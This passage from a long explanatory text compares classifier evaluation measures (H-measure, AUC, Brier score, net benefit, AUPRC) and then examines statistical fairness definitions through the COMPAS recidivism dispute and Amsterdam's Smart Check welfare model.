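Hand's remedy was to use the same spread of cost ratios for every model. Choose a distribution for $c$, average the lowest achievable cost over it to get $L$, and compare the result with $L_{\max}$, the average cost of a model whose scores carry no information:

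$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

Hand thought researchers should choose the distribution based on their knowledge of the problem, but also proposed a default so that results would be comparable. The default density, $6c(1-c)$, is highest where the two errors are equally bad and falls to zero at the extremes. Hand admitted this choice was arbitrary.

With the default, model X scores 0.03 and model Y scores 0.30, the opposite order to AUC. This is because about 91% of the default's weight is on thresholds above 18%, where X flags nobody. A hospital that considers a missed case as bad as 20 false alarms should still choose X.

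Researchers who tried the measure on rare events had a similar difficulty. One event had a base rate of 0.032%, so treating the two errors alike made little sense. Hand and Anagnostopoulos therefore moved the peak of the default cost distribution to the base rate in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012). If there are 1,000 legitimate card payments for every fraudulent one, the most likely cost ratio becomes 1,000. They reasoned that a false alarm means a phone call for the bank, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars.

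That is plausible for fraud, but the formula derives harm from rarity, as Peirce's measure did for tornadoes. The new default distribution is also very broad. In the fraud example it peaks at a cost ratio of 1,000, yet half its weight is on ratios below about 2.4. Hand and Anagnostopoulos conceded that no distribution could suit all researchers and problems, and that an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" remained. They still thought it better to fix one distribution for each problem than to let it vary from model to model.

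Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They considered this too optimistic, since users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best in practice. If the threshold is instead set at a randomly chosen patient's score, whatever the costs are, and all values of $c$ are equally likely, then expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every model. They also pointed out that $H$ is a variant of the existing area under the cost curve, and that its default was no less arbitrary than treating all values of $c$ as equally likely.

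This makes AUC consistent, but only on the odd assumption that people set thresholds without regard to costs. A hospital that did so would make poor decisions even with a perfect ranking. Hand and Anagnostopoulos answered that the assumption implies a screening programme is as likely to follow up almost everyone as hardly anyone. They accepted that AUC is coherent when there is a quota. If a clinic can see only 50 patients, it will see the 50 with the highest scores, so the threshold should depend on the model. But a clinic that knows its quota can compare models by counting the cases each finds within that quota.

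The way people set thresholds can decide which model is better. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) compared a model with an AUC of 0.79 to one with an AUC of 0.67. The first ranked people better but gave poor probabilities. When users took the probabilities at face value and set the threshold equal to $c$, the first model's average cost was 0.33, against 0.23 for the second. When they used only the ranking and flagged a share of people that depended on $c$, the first model's average cost fell to 0.19, against 0.25 for the second.

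### Proper scoring rules

If a model's users will rely on its probabilities, it makes sense to score the probabilities themselves. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Suppose a patient's true chance of cancer is $p$ and the model reports $q$. The expected score is

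$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, because a forecaster cannot improve it by reporting anything but the true probability. The average absolute difference looks similar but is not proper. With a true chance of 30%, the model would get its best expected score by reporting 0%.

The Brier score also turns out to be an average of error costs, this time over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1 equally. Take a healthy person with score $s$. A user whose threshold is $c$ flags this person wrongly whenever $c$ is below $s$, at a cost of $c$. A sick person with the same score goes unflagged whenever $c$ is above $s$, at a cost of $1 - c$. Adding up over all values of $c$ gives

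$$\int_0^s c\,dc = \frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad \int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}.$$

These are half the squared errors, so the average cost is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of one half. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get exactly the Brier score because they set the two costs at $2c$ and $2(1-c)$. The constant doesn't affect how the models rank.

Log loss, another proper score, is $-\ln s$ for a sick person and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a healthy one. It comes from the same calculation with each value of $c$ weighted by $1/(c(1-c))$, so cost ratios from 1 to 10 get as much total weight as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes severely, and the loss is infinite if a model gives a sick person a probability of zero.

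The table compares models X and Y on each measure.

| Measure | Cost ratios it covers | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with a threshold of 50% | Only 1 | 90% | 93% | Y |
| AUC | Those implied by each model's own scores | 0.72 | 0.69 | X |
| H-measure, original default | All, but mostly near 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 | Y |
| Brier score (lower is better) | All, with equal weight for each $c$ | 0.084 | 0.064 | Y |
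| Log loss (lower is better) | All, with equal weight for each multiple | 0.285 | 0.249 | Y |

Y wins four times out of five, but this is poor evidence for choosing it to detect a dangerous disease. The Brier score, for instance, gives half its weight to cost ratios at which a false alarm is worse than a missed case.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors can often name a range of sensible thresholds even if they can't agree on one. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis, which compares models across such a range. It uses net benefit, which is Peirce's profit formula with the benefit of one true positive as the unit. At a threshold $t$, for $n$ patients,

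$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. For models X and Y, three points on the curves are:

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Model X | Model Y | Refer everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0 |
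| 20% | 4 | 0 | 0.038 | −0.125 |

A doctor with a threshold of 5% or 10% should choose X, and one with a threshold of 20% should choose Y. At 5%, Y is no use, because it puts everybody's risk above the threshold and the doctor would refer all 1,000 patients anyway.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a real case. ADNEX is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide between conservative and more extensive surgery. The researchers tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of these women and 164 with benign tumours. Its net benefit was

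$$\frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894} \cdot \frac{1}{9} = 0.44.$$

Extensive surgery for everybody would have had a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX's net benefit is only slightly higher, which may seem surprising for a model with an AUC of 0.91. Compared with operating extensively on everyone, using ADNEX spares 296 women needless surgery but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, this is equivalent to finding about 13 extra cancers among the 894 women. The AUC does not show how large this gain is, because the gain depends on the threshold and on what doctors would do without the model.

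Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, and throughout that range it had a higher net benefit than either simple policy. A surgeon can therefore use it without choosing an exact cost ratio.

### Must a score cover every threshold?

In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score does not measure clinical usefulness, because it averages over cost ratios that no clinician would consider. They preferred net benefit at specific thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism but keep the Brier score, restricting it to a plausible range of thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. They move any prediction outside the range to the nearer end, compute the Brier score, and subtract what perfect predictions would have scored under the same restriction. Dividing by $2(b-a)$ gives the average cost over the range.

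The main example used by Flores and colleagues is tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about the risk at which a woman should take it, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, or cost ratios from about 59 to 32. The researchers compared four models, one of which they had trained to be most accurate around 2%. That model was clearly the worst by the ordinary Brier score, with 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. It was the best when the score was restricted to the range from 1.66% to 3%, scoring about 18% lower than the others. The researchers also reanalysed the examples used by Assel and colleagues, and found that the restricted Brier score ranked models much as net benefit at 5% did.

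Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit over the range instead, because its unit can change from patient to patient. Patients may agree on how bad it is to die of prostate cancer but disagree about the side effects of treatment. So a sick patient who dreads the side effects more benefits less from treatment, but averaging net benefit across such patients counts their benefits as equal. The Brier score keeps the harm of an untreated cancer fixed and varies the burden of treatment. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if treatment is equally burdensome for sick and healthy patients.

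Both sides want someone to state which cost ratios are plausible, and that choice can change which model has the lower cost. Model X has the lower average cost over thresholds from 5% to 10%, at 0.040 against 0.055 for model Y. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, Y has the lower average cost, at 0.053 against 0.059. Choosing a range is easier than choosing a single ratio, but a hospital still has to justify where the range ends.

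### Precision-recall curves and unequal groups

Common advice for rare conditions is to replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is called AUPRC. Supporters argue that AUC makes models look too good when positives are rare, because a low false positive rate can still mean far more false alarms than true cases, as with model B in the melanoma example. Liu and colleagues repeated the advice in 2026.

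McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute it. They show that the two areas differ in how they weigh false positives:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

In both formulas, $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such cases. AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of people the model flags at that threshold. This share is smallest at the top of the ranking, so false positives there count most.

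Suppose a model ranks two sick patients second and tenth, each just below a healthy person. Swapping either patient with the healthy person just above them corrects one pair, so both swaps raise AUC equally. Moving the higher-ranked patient from second to first raises the precision at that patient's rank from 1/2 to 1, while moving the other from tenth to ninth raises it from 2/10 to 2/9. The first swap therefore adds about 22 times as much to AUPRC.

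AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among high-scoring cases, which suits a chemist choosing a few promising molecules for expensive tests. In cancer screening, however, the patients most likely to be missed have low scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC over AUPRC there, although AUC gives these patients only equal weight.

AUPRC's emphasis on high scores can also favour one group of people over another. A group with a higher base rate will usually have more high scores, so corrections within that group tend to raise AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a model is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate and that rate shrinks towards zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only members of the other group.

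They tested the effect on artificial data with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%. In one experiment they repeatedly made 15 slightly different versions of the ranking by random shuffling and kept the best one. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the group with the higher base rate and made it worse in the other.

The results on real data were weaker. The researchers trained models on four data sets, covering income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but when the rates differed more, choosing models by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher rate more than choosing by AUC did. The rank correlation between the difference in base rates and this extra favouritism was 0.905. However, the base rates in these data sets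 differed much less than the fivefold gap in the artificial data. The experiments support avoiding AUPRC when groups have very different base rates, but they don't show that it does much harm when the rates are close.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better for rare conditions, and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The paper cited most often recommended looking at the precision-recall curve, which is different from ranking models by the area under it.

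### Guidance for medical models

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for models that support medical decisions against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that no wrong model can be expected to score better than the correct probabilities. It should also either describe a model's statistical quality or assess its usefulness with explicit costs, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

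Accuracy fails the first test unless the threshold is 50%. For example, ADNEX's probabilities were too low, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the strictly proper scores all improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got markedly worse. A hospital that used accuracy to choose between the two versions would have kept the one with the less reliable probabilities.

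The review defends AUC as a description of how well a model separates sick people from healthy ones. Hand's objection does not affect this use, as Flach and colleagues also noted, because the probability that a sick person is ranked above a healthy one has the same meaning for every model. Problems arise when people use AUC to measure how good a model's decisions will be. Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They recommend reporting AUC with a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for sick and healthy people, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

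In Flores and colleagues' survey of papers from 2024 machine learning conferences, AUC was the second most common measure after accuracy at ICML and FAccT, and the most common at CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers overall and fewer than 5% of those at ICML. Many of the researchers who wrote these papers train their models by minimising squared error or log loss, so they could report those scores on the test data with almost no extra effort.

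## Fairness written as equations, 2016 to 2026

Accuracy, F1 and AUC all pool everybody's results, so none of them shows who suffers from a model's mistakes. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica broke down by race the results of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. The program's maker, Northpointe, denied this, citing figures from the same data. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and within months researchers proved that a program can rarely satisfy both.

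### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers people scored in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, as Northpointe's guide does. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anyone who scored above 4 as flagged.

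| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones. In a reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a test can serve judges well and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

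Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, found that 63% of the Black defendants COMPAS had flagged went on to reoffend, compared with 59% of the white defendants it had flagged, so a flag predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias.

Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cutoff too low. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, but the ratio between them grew. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adds that a high cutoff fits poorly with published estimates, which treat missing a reoffender as between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the threshold rule, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging anyone whose risk is above 28%, and a ratio of 15 lowers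 that threshold to about 6%.

ProPublica also misinterpreted its figures. A flag multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white ones, so it was less informative about Black defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concludes from this that a flagged white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. In the reporters' own table, 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants, because Black defendants had higher odds to begin with.

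The data also had a flaw, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces to how the reporters assembled their data set. Their method raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting this hardly changes the error rates, because each is a share of reoffenders alone or of non-reoffenders alone. But if the error rates stayed exactly the same, precision for all defendants together would fall from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but a flag was a weaker sign of future arrest than either side had thought.

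### Four definitions and their moral claims

The dispute made researchers spell out what equal treatment by a model could mean. Four definitions come up most often.

| Definition | What must be equal between groups | Moral claim | COMPAS, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | No group should carry more of the burden, or get less of the benefit | 59% and 35% |
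| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | People who behave alike should run the same risk of a mistake | 45% and 23%; 28% and 48% |
| Equal predictive value | Precision | A flag should be equally good grounds for action against anyone | 63% and 59% |
| Calibration | The share of people at each score who reoffend | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it | Roughly equal |

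Demographic parity doesn't depend on what people go on to do. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and college admissions, where the law may call for similar selection rates across groups, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. American regulators' four-fifths rule for hiring is a looser version of demographic parity.

The case for equal error rates is about what people deserve. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) says that people in the higher-scoring group who don't reoffend "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same risk for every group. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have a reason to take race into account when reading it.

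A program can be calibrated without having equal predictive value across groups. Suppose it gives people a risk of either 60% or 90%, these scores are accurate in both groups, and it flags everyone at or above 60%. If most of the flagged people in one group are at 60% and most in the other are at 90%, precision will be much higher in the second group, even though a given score means the same risk in both.

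### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova showed with a short calculation that equal precision and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, so that $pN$ of them will reoffend. The number of correct flags is recall times $pN$. Chouldechova calls precision positive predictive value (PPV). Each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones on average:

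$$FP = \text{recall} \times pN \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{recall}.$$

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.6 and each group has 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the program correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group with a base rate of 20%, it correctly flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 10%. A person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

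A court could require a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but then precision or recall would have to differ between them. If recall stayed at 60%, precision in the higher-risk group would have to rise to 86%, so flagged people in that group would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the other. If precision stayed at 60%, recall in the higher-risk group would have to fall to 15%, and the program would miss 425 of its 500 reoffenders.

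The formula explains much, but not all, of the gap ProPublica found. If precision and recall had been equal for both groups, the different base rates in Broward County would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS's higher recall for Black defendants widened the gap, while its slightly higher precision for them narrowed it.

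Chouldechova then calculated how the gap would affect sentences. If a court adds a fixed penalty for everyone with a high score, the average difference in punishment between the groups, among people who will not reoffend, is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score at ProPublica's cutoff added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. If a high score led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

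### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on where a court puts the cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
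- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No method of scoring can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. To see why, let $x$ be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and $y$ the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal its base rate $p$, so

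$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If $y$ is less than 1, this is possible only when both groups also have the same $p/(1-p)$, and therefore the same base rate. If $y$ is 1, then $x$ is 0, and the scores are perfect.

When base rates are equal, a program can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score, but that score doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

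The theorem applies to people as well as programs, including a judge who estimates each defendant's risk by instinct. Replacing COMPAS with a judge would therefore not remove the conflict, and it would make the error rates harder to calculate.

### A choice between views of the world

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the definitions. A common response to the theorem is that people have to choose among the definitions according to their values. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, connect a similar choice to beliefs about the world that data can't confirm. Their main example is a college that wants to admit students by ability but can only see exam results and grades.

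If "what you see is what you get", results and grades closely reflect ability, so the fair policy is to treat applicants with similar records similarly. The opposing belief is that "we're all equal", meaning that each social group has about the same spread of ability. A difference in average results must then come from something else, such as badly designed questions. A college can also adopt this second view without believing it literally, if it thinks that applicants should not lose out because of poor schools. Whether or not the college believes it literally, the fair policy under this view is to admit groups at similar rates.

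Friedler and colleagues proved that each policy achieves its aim if the belief behind it is true. A policy based on a false belief can do harm. For example, if two groups differ in ability and exams exaggerate the difference, admitting both at the same rate would turn away some applicants who are more able than people admitted from the other group.

This explains disagreements over demographic parity better than it explains the COMPAS dispute. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the two beliefs to reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same crime, two groups that reoffend equally often will have different arrest rates. Someone who suspects this has reason to distrust both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's precision, because they all come from arrest records.

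Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people disagree about what fairness means, so competing formulas for it may be attempts to measure different things. They want people to debate those meanings openly, because a debate conducted in mathematics is harder for the people affected to join. In the COMPAS case, that would mean asking what the courts owe a defendant who would not reoffend, and whether they owe it even if a flag then means different things for defendants of different races.

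### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Another response is that the conflict is less troubling than it looks, because some of the definitions don't measure fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined people in two rooms tossing coins of known bias. In room 1, half of the 100 people have coins with an 80% chance of heads, and half have coins with a 20% chance. In room 2, the chances are 60% and 40%. A program reads the correct chance off each coin and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%.

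| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected heads | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong predictions of heads | 10 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% |

The program treats every coin by the same rule and uses the best information anyone could have, so it doesn't seem to wrong anyone. Yet in room 2 its false positive rate is twice as high and its precision is lower. Only calibration and demographic parity hold in this example, and demographic parity would fail too if one room had more coins that favoured heads. Hedden concluded that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness might require.

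Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel had made a related objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A group's error rates depend on how many of its members are close to the threshold, as the coins in room 2 are. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even if a court estimates everyone's risk correctly and holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel did not think calibration was enough either. If a bank scored people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and payment history, its scores might be calibrated even though it refused loans to reliable customers in poor areas.

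The coin example assumes that the program can read every label. Suppose the coins in room 2 also had chances of 80% and 20%, but smudged labels led the program to give them all intermediate values. The program might still be calibrated, but its higher error rate in that room would come from poor information that somebody could improve. COMPAS is closer to this case, because no defendant has a known chance of reoffending. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a program is unfair, but they are a good reason to check whether it has worse information about one group.

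### Changing what a flag leads to

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, the social scientist danah boyd and three colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness is a property of a whole system, such as a court, rather than of the software inside it. A developer may promise that racial disparities will stay below some limit if judges follow the program's thresholds. But judges follow such advice inconsistently, so the disparities may exceed the limit in court even if they stay below it on test data.

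Selbst and colleagues add that an equation can miss what makes an act unfair. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, yet the two cases look identical in a table of outcomes. People also keep arguing about what counts as discrimination and changing the law accordingly, but a definition is hard to dispute or change once it is part of a program.

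Ben Green took this criticism further in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). The theorems apply when groups have different base rates and an institution uses a prediction to decide who gets what. Green argued that reformers should try to change both conditions, by reducing the inequalities behind the base rates and by making adverse decisions less harmful. In Chouldechova's sentencing calculation, for example, halving the penalty halves the difference in average punishment, even if the scores stay the same.

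Although this doesn't tell judges how to decide cases while social inequality persists, it gives legislators an option that comparing scores would not suggest. For example, if most people who miss court have forgotten the date or can't get there, a county could use high scores to decide who gets a reminder and a lift to court.

### How large is the conflict in practice?

The theorems rule out exact equality, but they don't show that the remaining differences must be large. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues allowed a small margin of error between groups and experimented on five real data sets. They found many models with nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates, even when base rates differed moderately.

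Chouldechova's formula shows how small differences in precision and recall can close a gap in false positive rates. If two groups have base rates of 30% and 25%, and precision and recall are 60% in both, their false positive rates are about 17% and 13%. If precision is instead 62% and recall 58% in the higher-risk group, and precision is 58% and recall 62% in the other, both false positive rates are about 15%. Many people might accept these differences of four percentage points in precision and recall.

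With the base rates in ProPublica's data, 51% and 39%, the compromise is harder to accept. Making both false positive rates 33% would require differences of about eight points each in precision and recall. Those are still much smaller than the differences ProPublica found, 20 points in recall and 21 in false positive rates. But the formula shows only that the figures are consistent with each other, not that COMPAS is accurate enough to reach them. The court would also have to flag white defendants at lower scores than Black defendants, which would mean treating some people with the same score differently because of their race.

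Better predictions also reduce the conflict. In the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 20%, raising precision and recall from 60% to 90% in both groups would cut the false positive rate from 40% to 10% in the first group and from 10% to 2.5% in the second. The gap between the groups would fall from 30 percentage points to 7.5. Whether that gap is small enough is still a value judgement, like any other acceptance level.

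### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to deal with these conflicts openly. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. False positives matter because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home. A national scandal also showed how badly such systems can go wrong. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

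Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated Smart Check and published their findings in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality, including these:

| Measure | Formula | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.0% | 34.6% |
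| False positive share | FP / everyone | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% | 60.4% |

As with COMPAS, precision was somewhat higher for the group that the model flagged more often, but innocent members of that group were much more likely to be flagged than innocent people outside it.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry an equal burden of needless investigations. It rejected equal precision because it thought precision measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

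The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but its denominator is everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones had applications that needed investigating. If the city had made the false positive shares exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

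In its first test, in 2022, the model did badly by the city's own definition. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article, adds that it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

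The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and about equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

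The difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, however, grew substantially, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That claim goes further than the theorems, which rule out perfect equality on every measure but allow a more accurate model to narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting added no information about applicants, so it's less surprising that it redistributed the errors.

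### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the biases reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main purpose, because it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

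Lighthouse Reports has a partial explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A threshold that suited the training data was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have reduced needless investigations, but this mismatch would not explain why the bias changed direction.

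Chance may have contributed to the differences between groups, and neither account of the pilot gives a margin of error for them. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap would amount to only 18 people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The real numbers may have been more conclusive, but a pilot of this size could easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that isn't there.

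The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

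Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city had held the model to a standard it did not apply to its staff. But the model had not proved better than the caseworkers at finding problem applications, so keeping it would have meant more investigations for little benefit.

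### Results since the pilot

Equalising a measure doesn't always help the people who were worse off. A court using COMPAS could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging about 318 more white defendants, without wrongly flagging any fewer Black defendants. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Joachim Baumann worked out the best decisions a model can make under various fairness constraints. He found that in some cases a constraint meant to increase fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off. This is a reason to check how many people in each group are harmed, as well as the gap between groups.

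In 2026, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its causes rather than optimising a finished system. For welfare fraud, she suggests that it might be better to prevent people from committing it in the first place. Benefit recipients' doubts go beyond the choice of formula. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that offering a right of appeal raised their trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

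Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Baumann helped Allegheny County in Pennsylvania build a similar system, which directs outreach so that rental assistance is distributed more effectively. A false positive there may lead to an unnecessary phone call, while a false negative may leave a household without help with the rent. Recall would therefore be the first metric to compare between groups, and Amsterdam's chosen measure left it out.

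## What stands in for the goal: labels and proxies, 2019 to 2026

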